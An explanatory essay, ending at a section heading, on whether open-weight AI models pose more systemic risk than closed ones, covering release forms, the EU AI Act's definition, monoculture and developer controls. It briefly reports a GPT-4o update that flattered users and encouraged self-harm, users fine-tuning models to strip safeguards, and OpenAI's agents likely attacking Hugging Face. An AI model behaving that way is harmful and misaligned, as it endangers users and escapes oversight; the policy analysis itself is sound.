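# Systemic risk from openly available general-purpose AI models, and whether regulators should focus on them more than on closed models

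## Open and closed general-purpose models, and the claim in dispute

General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images, programming and operating other software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have published models that anyone can download, run and change. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether downloadable models put society at greater risk than those kept on company servers, and whether regulators should therefore focus on them.

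### Weights, fine-tuning and access through a service

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does with its input. For example, a very simple spam filter might multiply the number of times "prize" occurs in a message by 2, multiply the number of times "meeting" occurs by −1, add the results, and block the message if the total is above 3. The 2 and the −1 are the weights. Anyone who has them can run the filter or alter it, and changing the 2 to a 0 would stop it from ever blocking a message.

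Language models work on the same principle, with billions of weights in many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts these weights whenever the model gets an example wrong, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. For instance, developers might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images so that it does better in radiology. Fine-tuning on different examples can also teach a model to answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse.

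Most people use a model through a service and never handle its weights. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot can send each customer's question to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and pass the model's reply back. Under this arrangement, as Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) explain in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, the developer decides who gets access, logs what customers do and can cut off misuse. When a user downloads the model instead, the two deal with each other only once, and control then passes to the user. The user also has to find the computing power to run the model, and without enough of it may be unable to load the model at all. Hosting companies partly fill that gap. Firms from Amazon to Together AI run open weights on their own machines and sell access to them, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's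 Open AI Models* points out.

### From internal use to full publication

Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale from those kept entirely in-house to those released with all their data and code, with several arrangements in between. Some companies keep their strongest systems towards the cautious end. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that do defensive security work.

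| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | The experimental OpenAI model that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025 |
| Access for selected users | Chosen organisations use the model on the developer's terms | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Public service | Customers send requests and build products on the replies | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
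| Service that allows fine-tuning | Customers also adapt the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can copy, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Anyone can also study how the developer trained the model | BLOOM (BigScience), whose licence restricts some uses |

A model is open if its weights can be downloaded. A model offered only through a service is closed, even if the service allows fine-tuning. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma".

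People often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", which overstates how much has been released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot reproduce it. The weights matter most for risk because users need them to repurpose the model. A model released with its weights is therefore called an open-weight model, whether or not anything else is released with it.

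The terms "open" and "closed" describe individual model releases, and only loosely describe companies. OpenAI sells access to closed models, but in August 2025 it also published the weights of two others, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Alibaba's Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world, but Ding and Anderson report that the company released the latest version of its flagship model in late 2026 without the weights.

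### What makes a model general-purpose

The maker of a spam filter can test it on its one job before selling it, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs to test. Küspert and colleagues describe such a model as a building block that other companies use to make hundreds of single-purpose products. They cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which by early 2023 was used in more than 600 applications with over 100 purposes. Küspert and colleagues also note that European product law assumes every product has an intended purpose, while a general-purpose model's purposes are by definition undetermined.

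Engineers also distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or replies. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the model and decides whether to run any filter with it.

### The argument in five premises

People usually make only parts of the case for singling out open-weight models, and hardly anyone publicly endorses all of it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander asked who was leading the campaign for restriction and answered that nobody had admitted to it. The argument below combines the points that people do make.

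1. Systemic risk grows with a model's ability and with its reach, meaning the number of people and organisations that use it, directly or through products built on it.
2. Publishing the weights removes the developer's means of limiting harm.
3. Adaptable models acquire uses and abilities that no test before release covers.
4. Open-weight models are close enough to the frontier, the most capable models of the day, for this to matter.
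5. The risk that open release adds exceeds the benefit that it adds.

Therefore regulators should give open-weight models more attention than closed ones.

Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of harm that spreads through a society or market beyond the people it first affects, though lawmakers and scientists draw the boundary in different places. Premise 1, that this risk grows with a model's capability and reach, seems plausible, but it applies equally to closed and open models. If a closed model is more capable and has more users than an open one, premise 1 implies that the closed model poses more systemic risk.

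The loss of control is the least contested part. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate it with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies defending such models, grants that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Still, it is slightly too strong to say that release removes the developer's control, because a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data beforehand. Hosting sites can also take a model down, and Bengio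 and colleagues think a takedown would deter many casual misusers but not determined ones.

Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tests may be able to anticipate the effects of such changes. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues did this to one closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

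Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones run from several months to about a year. One result supports the premise that open models are close to closed ones but weakens the premise that releasing them adds risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b just 1.2 percentage points behind its frontier closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. But two open-weight models that were already online, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well, so on this one measure the release added little to what people could already download. Researchers call the risk a release adds its marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small additions, each acceptable alone, can still add up to a large risk.

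The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Whether open release does more harm than good bears on whether to publish a given model, but regulators' priorities should depend on how open and closed models compare and on what regulators can do about each. Someone could accept all five premises and still hold that the largest risks come from a few closed laboratories, which a regulator can inspect. "More attention" is also vague, since it could mean a ban, a licence, or an extra round of tests.

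### Who holds which position in late 2026

The dispute became public in July 2026. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions against Chinese laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that officials accused the laboratories of stealing American research through "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. By August 2 the letter had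 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and the list that Microsoft posted later that month has about 270 names.

The signatories praise open weights for making advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available", the same properties that worry the other side. They concede "real and distinct risks" but deny that prohibition is the right response. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers find and repair more flaws in open models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training resources, and no "premature restrictions". The letter bases its case on the history of open-source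 software and cites no studies of AI models. Many of the signatories also sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from free models. This does not make them wrong, but it makes the number of signatories weak evidence about risk.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement published by Anthropic on July 27. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Open weights may carry a higher risk, he writes, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce that risk, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He wants mandatory safety tests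 before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the reverse, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models are in fact more dangerous. So he accepts most of premise 2 but not the conclusion, at least as a rule about categories. In practice his position may differ little from that conclusion, because a test that accounts for how easily users can remove safeguards could fail an open model and pass the same model behind a service. Amodei also does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander thought the statement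 ambiguous for a related reason. The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei's praise would then no longer cover the best of them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, rejects the argument. It says Hillary Clinton and others have repeated the belief that open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones, and replies that the greater danger is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Its case is mostly about cost, flexibility and competition, so it addresses the benefit side of premise 5 far more than the risk. It gives one security example, an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which it blames on Anthropic's Claude, but OpenAI found in July 2026 that its own agents had likely carried out the attack. The Manhattan Institute, another free-market think tank, proposes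 that laboratories get legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

Many researchers think the open/closed division is the wrong place to start. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model's degree of openness depends on its demonstrated safety. They note that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models of July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others, and it is hard to see what single rule would suit all ten. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise covers only open-weight models near the frontier. Tse, Galeev and colleagues leave systemic risk off their list of dangers, arguing that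 no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. The omission is partly a matter of labelling, because under "accident risks" they describe flaws that spread from a few open base models into many products and cause cascading failures, which most people would call systemic. Z.AI also publishes open-weight models, so it has a stake in the conclusion.

Alexander, who calls himself neutral, sees little sense in spending political capital on banning open models now. He expects criminals to use them for hacking and the damage to provoke a government response well before it becomes unbearable. He says the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one.

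No government has yet adopted the conclusion in full. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and advised building the capacity to monitor them and to act as their abilities grew. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US had imposed no general ban on those models as of mid-October 2026. The nearest thing to a rule that is stricter on weights than on services comes from China, the leading supplier of open models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that draft controls proposed by two Chinese ministries in 2026 could restrict the transfer abroad of the most advanced models, but would not cover access to certain AI services through websites and APIs. Analysts quoted by Ding and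 Anderson see strategic control of the technology as one of Beijing's aims, which is a different reason from the five premises.

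## What makes a risk systemic

The first premise, that systemic risk grows with a model's ability and reach, is hard to check without defining "systemic risk". Bank regulators used the term long before AI companies did, and they used it for two quite different kinds of failure.

### How banks fail together

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 million euros, and B has 8 million euros of capital to absorb losses. If A goes bankrupt and repays nothing, B goes bankrupt too, and B's creditors may also fail even though they never dealt with A. In this case, the failure spreads through loans from one institution to another. Now suppose three banks have never lent to one another but all hold the same kind of mortgage bond. If the bonds lose half their value, all three banks can fail in the same week without any of them causing the others to fail. Economists call this kind of shared holding a common exposure.

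Definitions in finance lean towards one or the other. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) collects several, including one by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. That definition fits the bank that never gets its money back. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who mean the breakdown of a whole system, as evidenced by most or all of its parts moving together. Their definition also fits the mortgage bonds. EU financial law refers more loosely to a disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

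Regulators have since applied the idea to computer security. Hacker and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a 2023 law on the computer systems of financial firms, recognises that systemic cyber risk often starts with many firms relying on a few outside suppliers, such as cloud companies. A bank that uses a closed AI model to answer its customers depends on a similar supplier.

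### Large harms, frequent harms and systemic ones

A risk is systemic because of how its harm spreads, whereas "catastrophic" describes how large the harm is. A dam burst that kills thousands of people in one town but leaves the next valley untouched is catastrophic but hardly systemic. A fault that stops card payments across a continent for a day is systemic, though it may kill nobody. An engineered pandemic would be both. People often conflate the two terms, and Hacker and colleagues note that some AI companies use "catastrophic" in their safety frameworks for risks that others call systemic.

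Harm can be common without being systemic. In a 2003 report on systemic risks, the OECD gave car accidents as its example of harm that is common but has only an isolated effect on society. Fraud with cloned voices is similar. Ten thousand such frauds are a serious problem for the police, but one victim's loss does not make another's more likely. The frauds could become systemic if people stopped believing phone calls from their own banks. That would harm people whom no fraudster ever called, and the total damage would exceed the sum of the victims' losses. Hacker and colleagues make this kind of collective harm one of their four tests for a systemic risk, along with scale, irreversibility and the complexity that lets effects cascade.

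### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, so software for a sensitive use such as hiring carried more duties than a spam filter. A model with no fixed use did not fit this scheme. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary on the political agreement of December 2023, recounts how ChatGPT's success pushed lawmakers during the negotiations to add a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

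The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3, point 65. The definition, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page in May 2026, sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be a risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer through the companies that build on the model to the people who use their products.

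The AI Act's definition is much broader than the banking definitions. Carey observes that financial systemic risk concerns failures within a network of institutions, whereas the AI Act also covers a model's effects on society, such as eroding democratic processes or reinforcing inequality. Finance also has past crises to learn from, and Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models speculative and diffuse by comparison.

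The condition about capabilities largely determines which models the definition covers. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Wide use can satisfy the condition about market impact but not this one, so an open-weight model that trails the leaders by a year could be built into thousands of products and still fall outside the definition. An unchanged model can also stop meeting the definition because its competitors have improved. Hacker and colleagues call this the moving target problem, and point to GPT-3 and other older models that are still built into many applications.

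They also consider a more generous reading, in which any risk from writing text and making images might count because the most advanced models can do both, even if lesser models pose the same risk. They would like this reading to be right but doubt it, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and to the computing power used in training. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines support this doubt by describing systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

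The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, comes much closer to the argument for singling out open models. It says that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", which is the argument's first premise almost word for word. It also lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on that risk, which covers most of the second premise. But it says that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle, so it does not treat publication as the start of the risk. Recitals also only guide the reading of a law and create no duties of their own, and the definition in Article 3 does not mention how a developer releases a model.

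The Commission can also designate individual models using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion covers a model's test results and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". In the argument about open models, adaptability is a broader idea that concerns how far outsiders can change a model after release. The table lists each criterion with the effect of publishing the weights.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Effect of publishing the weights |
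|---|---|
| Number of parameters (roughly, of weights) | None |
| Quality or size of the training data | None at release; users can train further on their own data |
| Computing power used in training | None at release; fine-tuning usually adds little |
| Kinds of input and output, such as text or images | None at release; users can add more |
| Test results, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, access to tools | Users can raise all of these afterwards |
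| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Probably raises use, but many users never register |
| Number of registered end-users | The same |

The entries on users don't fit open models well. A company that sells access to a closed model has a customer list, whereas a developer that posts its weights online may know the number of downloads, but a single download can serve one student or a hosting company with a million customers. Counting registered users therefore tends to understate the reach of open models, and would do so most for the successful ones.

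The European Commission has said, in preliminary remarks about AI agents, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk. This criterion is hard to apply to a downloaded model because the user chooses the tools. A regulator would have to judge the model by the tools people are likely to attach to it.

The law does allow regulators to consider how a model is released. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds could reflect "the way the model will be placed on the market" and the number of people it may affect, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its impact equals that of models above it. Hacker and colleagues think such a model must still meet the definition in Article 3, and so would still need frontier ability. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, selects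 the largest platforms and search engines by reach alone, at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar test for AI models would first catch those with the most users, open or closed.

### Carey's objection

Carey argues that the concept makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law when it should have reduced it. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular because it refers to whatever the best models can do at the time, and any threshold is based on the performance of past models. This gives developers little help in predicting whether their next model will count. Annex XIII does not say how to weigh its criteria against one another, or whether a model must meet all of them. Carey calls such rules empty formulas, borrowing the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase for rules that leave every real decision open.

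He uses fishing to illustrate the danger of writing unsettled science into law. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. Experts later questioned the policy because taking the large fish left a genetically poorer stock.

Carey's second complaint is that the law leaves much of the detail for developers to fill in. They helped to shape the Code of Practice, the official guidance on how to comply, and he expects companies to favour risks that engineers can measure. His example is the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights to a list of matters for "potential consideration". The final Code of July 2025 did not fully reverse this. Hacker and colleagues report that it names fundamental rights as a type of risk but leaves them off the list that every developer of such a model must assess. The four risks on that list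 are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The third complaint is that the Act assigns systemic risk to models rather than to the systems built from them, although a model harms nobody until someone puts it into a product. A company could build a widely used product on a model with systemic risk and face only light duties if the product falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. This gap is wider for open-weight models, because their publishers usually cannot monitor or cut off the companies that build on them.

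Carey is more persuasive on the last two points than on the first. He says the compute threshold wrongly assumes that smaller models are free of systemic risk, but the threshold is only a presumption, and he describes the Commission's power to designate models that fall below it. Some vagueness is also normal. The EU's regulation on financial systemic risk says that all types of financial intermediaries may be systemically important to some degree, and supervisors have worked with that broad wording for years. But they have data on which banks failed and why, and AI regulators have no equivalent. Carey does not conclude that general-purpose models should go unregulated, and he admits that his most natural remedy, more duties for the firms that build products, could overwhelm small companies.

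### One event that spreads, or one flaw in many places

The bankrupt bank and the mortgage bonds both have counterparts in AI. In one case, for example, someone uses a model to release a pathogen or disable a power grid, and the effects spread through society by themselves. Recital 110 describes this as a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city. In the other, many organisations rely on the same model for different purposes, and a flaw in it makes them all fail at around the same time.

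Creating a pathogen takes a very capable model but only one malicious user, so it makes little difference whether the model has a thousand other users or a billion. A shared flaw can cause simultaneous failures even in a mediocre model that nobody misuses, but only if the model has many users. Capability and reach therefore mostly contribute to different disasters, although the first premise treats them as parts of a single quantity called systemic risk. The four risks on the Code of Practice's compulsory list mainly involve a capable model doing or enabling something dangerous. Simultaneous failure has no entry of its own, although the Code does mention cascading effects and reach among the features that can make a risk worse.

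Suppose 100 firms each rely on a model for an essential function, and each firm has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is two a year whether the firms use 100 different models or one, because 100 times 0.02 is 2 in both cases. But if they share a model, they also share its flaws, so their failures are more likely to happen together.

| | 100 models that fail independently | One shared flaw |
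|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 0.003% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 0.02 to the power 100, or about 1 in 10 to the power 170 | 2% |

In most years the shared model looks better. Someone who watched the 100 firms for a decade would probably see no failures among those that shared a model and about twenty among those that didn't. They might well recommend sharing.

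Whether the bunching is worse depends on how harm adds up. If each failure costs a million euros regardless of how many other firms fail, the expected cost is the same in both columns. Usually, though, each failure does more harm when other firms fail too. If two of 100 payroll companies go down, their customers can switch to the other 98, but if all 100 go down, their customers' employees don't get paid. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail. Expected harm is then about 6 units a year with independent failures and 200 with a shared flaw. For the two to be equal, the shared model's yearly chance of failure would have to be about 34 times lower, at 0.06%. The square is only an assumption, and a regulator would need to find out how easily customers can switch in each industry.

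Complete independence is unrealistic too. Developers train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. Hacker and colleagues list separate models failing together as its own type of systemic risk. Real cases fall somewhere between the two columns. If half of each firm's risk comes from a common flaw, the chance that all 100 fail is still about 1%. Almost all of that 1% comes from the common flaw, so it barely changes however careful each firm is about its other risks.

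### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the word "monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with a region that plants a single variety of potato and can lose its whole harvest to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm does not fail. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second firm hires the best candidate left on its list.

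A small example shows how sharing can backfire. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. When a human evaluator ranks them, the probability of a given ranking halves for each pair it puts in the wrong order. The algorithm is slightly more accurate because each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5. It therefore puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a human.

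If both firms use their own evaluators, each hires someone worth 1.241 on average. If only one switches to the algorithm, it gets 1.277 and its rival gets 1.229. The rival then gains by switching too, but once both have switched, each gets 1.236, less than when they used their own evaluators. Both do worse because a shared ranking makes them misjudge the same person, whereas with separate evaluators, one firm can recognize a good candidate whom the other underrates.

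The loss here is about half a percent. If the algorithm were slightly better, at 61% instead of 60%, sharing it would produce the better outcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist under fairly general conditions, but not that they are common or that the losses are large. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that firms will get the best overall outcome if each picks the most accurate tool.

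In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether mistakes fall on the same people by comparing how often a person gets a bad result from every decision-maker with how often this would happen by chance. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject one good applicant in 1,000. If they actually reject 20 in 1,000, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 20, and something is causing the employers to reject the same people.

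Bommasani and colleagues tested systems on standard fairness datasets and found that those trained on the same data reliably produced more of these repeated failures. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. So firms with separate models can still share a flaw. For systems built from a common general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how the model was adapted. These laboratory tests show that the effect can occur, but not how often it affects real applicants.

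### Discrimination and error at scale

An applicant rejected by one biased employer can apply to another, but that does not help if every employer's software rejects them for the same mistaken reason. When this happens to a whole group, its members face a problem that no single employer created. This looks like systemic risk in the ordinary sense, yet the AI Act may well not cover it.

Hacker and colleagues' main objection to the definition is that it seems to leave out bias. The definition covers risks specific to the most advanced models, but machine-learning systems have produced bias since the 2010s, so it is hard to call bias specific to those models. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are not specific to them either. The definition also requires an impact on the "Union market", although unequal treatment violates people's dignity whether or not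 it shows up in market figures. Yet Recital 110, which helps explain the law, plainly lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among the risks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had already raised the question, soon after the December 2023 agreement, of whether the known risks of smaller models would be left out even once those risks became systemic.

One reason to define systemic risk narrowly is that the Act already bans some discriminatory uses of AI and imposes duties on other uses, such as hiring and exam grading, and the Commission may prefer to deal with bias through those rules. Another is that if every model that sometimes produces biased or false text posed a systemic risk, almost every general-purpose model would qualify, and the category would do little to distinguish between models.

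Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the strictest duties to a few models, to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement. They want the Act to present this as a choice about whom to regulate and to stop implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm. They are probably right. The present wording also affects the comparison between open and closed models, because under it an older open-weight model can spread the same error through thousands of products without counting as a systemic risk.

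### Whether openness makes a shared flaw more likely

A closed service concentrates control in its developer, who can change the model for every customer in an afternoon. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its repair each reached the service's users together. The developer, or a government with power over it, can also withdraw a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days in 2026, and any business that depended on it and had no substitute ready would have lost access for that whole time, even if its own systems were working well.

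When people run a model on their own machines, nobody else can suspend it or repair it for them. The developer can publish corrected weights, but each user has to install them, and some won't hear about the problem or won't want to risk breaking a product that works. Similarly, Hacker and colleagues point out that older models in general can stay in critical systems without proper updates while attackers learn more about their weaknesses.

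In the example of the 100 firms, someone might discover a dangerous flaw on day 10, with a fix ready on day 11. If the firms rent a closed model, all of them are safe from then on, after a total of 1,100 days of exposure (100 firms times 11 days). If they run copies of an open model, and 60 install the fix at once while 40 never do, the total by the end of the year is 15,260 days (60 firms times 11 days, plus 40 firms times 365 days). But in an 18-day suspension, the firms that rent would lose a total of 1,800 working days, while firms with their own copies would lose none. The main uncertainty is whether 40 is a realistic number. If every firm updated promptly, the open model would have no disadvantage here.

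Releasing a model openly seems to lower the risk that all its users lose access to it on the same day, but to raise the risk that a known flaw stays in use for years. The sudden loss could be the greater danger for a hospital, while the unrepaired flaw is probably the greater danger for software that attackers probe constantly.

Openness could also reduce the number of firms that share a flaw, because users can fine-tune their copies in different ways. It is unclear how much this helps. Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results, which suggest that the effect depends on the method of adaptation. A derivative model can also inherit faults from its base model, as Concordia AI and Z.AI warn.

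The number of independent models in use makes a bigger difference than whether any of them is open. If the 100 firms split between two models whose failures are unrelated, the chance that all 100 fail in the same year drops from 2% to 0.04%. Open weights can help, since a firm that rents a closed model can keep an open one in reserve. This gives some support to the claim in the open letter Microsoft published that reliance on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. But the reserve has to be independent in practice. If both models run on the same cloud company's machines, a failure at that company disables both.

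## Accessibility: how many people can use a model, and who can stop them

By OpenAI's count in September 2026, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. It is about as accessible as a product can be in the ordinary sense, but its models are closed, so OpenAI can cut off any user. If a student trains a small model and posts its weights on Hugging Face, and twelve people download it, the model has very few users, but nobody can stop them from using it. People who worry about open-weight models often use "accessible" to mean both that many people can use a model and that nobody can stop them, which makes the argument look stronger than it is.

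### Reach, and the absence of a gatekeeper

"Accessible" can mean that many people can use a model, or that nobody can deny people access to it, monitor what they do with it, or withdraw it later. A model can have either property without the other.

| | The developer can refuse, watch and withdraw | Nobody can do so for every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Many users | ChatGPT | Alibaba's Qwen models |
| Few users | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | The student's model |

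Premise 1 of the argument, that systemic risk grows with ability and reach, uses the first sense of accessibility. Premise 2, that publication removes the developer's means of limiting harm, uses the second. The two senses are easy to confuse. The fact that anyone can download an open model doesn't show that more people use it, or that it poses more systemic risk as a result.

The number of people who can use a model matters most when many products built on it share a flaw. Deliberate misuse takes only one user, so the risk depends on whether anyone can deny that person access.

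Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million wants to do something terrible. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would include 1,200 such people, and if OpenAI caught 99% of them, 12 would get through. An open-weight model with 10 million private users would have 10 such people, and nobody would catch them, so the two models would have about the same number of successful misusers. But the 1,188 people OpenAI turned away could download the open model, and if it were good enough for their purposes, about 1,200 people would get what they wanted. The number of people who use an open model now is therefore a poor guide to how many will misuse it, because misusers have more reason than anyone else to prefer it.

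### What a developer can do before and after publication

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has roughly six ways to limit what people do with it. Once the weights are public, a company that hosts the model for others can use some of these, but nobody can use them on a private copy.

| Means of control | Closed service | Open-weight model on a host's servers | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
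| Identity checks | Developer decides | Host decides | None |
| Usage monitoring | Developer can read requests | Host can read requests | None |
| Rate limits | Developer sets them | Host sets them | Only the user's hardware |
| Account removal | Developer can do it | Host can do it | There is no account |
| Updates | Reach every user | Host chooses whether to install | User chooses |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends use at that host | Impossible |

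As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, a developer loses these powers only over the copies that people download. A company like Moonshot can still monitor customers who use its own service, but those customers know they can leave.

A company that sells access to a closed model can check who its customers are first. The developer of an open-weight model can require people to register before downloading it, as Meta did with Llama, but anyone who is approved can repost the model without that requirement. A licence can also forbid certain uses or users. This has some effect on large companies, which can expect lawsuits if they break the terms, but almost none on criminals.

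People can also get around identity checks on closed services. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint November 2026 report that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American frontier models. If companies can do this on a large scale, a determined individual can probably open one false account.

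**Usage monitoring.** A developer that sees a customer ask 500 questions about one hospital's computer network can investigate before any harm occurs. It can't see what people ask a copy of the model that they run themselves, so it may learn of misuse only from the victims, the police or outside researchers.

**Rate limits.** Suppose a hacker needs a million attempts to find a weakness, and a service limits each account to 50 requests an hour. With one account, this would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years, but with 1,000 false accounts it would take 20 hours. Rate limits therefore depend on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. Someone with a private copy of the model can make attempts as fast as their hardware allows.

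A customer banned from a closed model can return under another name, but has to get past the identity checks again and may lose stored work. The developer of an open-weight model can sue someone who breaks its licence, if it can identify them and a court will hear the case.

Releasing corrected weights helps prevent accidents among users who install them, and most users have a reason to, because they don't want their product to fail. It does very little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants a model to write malware won't install an update that makes it refuse.

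### Why OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss

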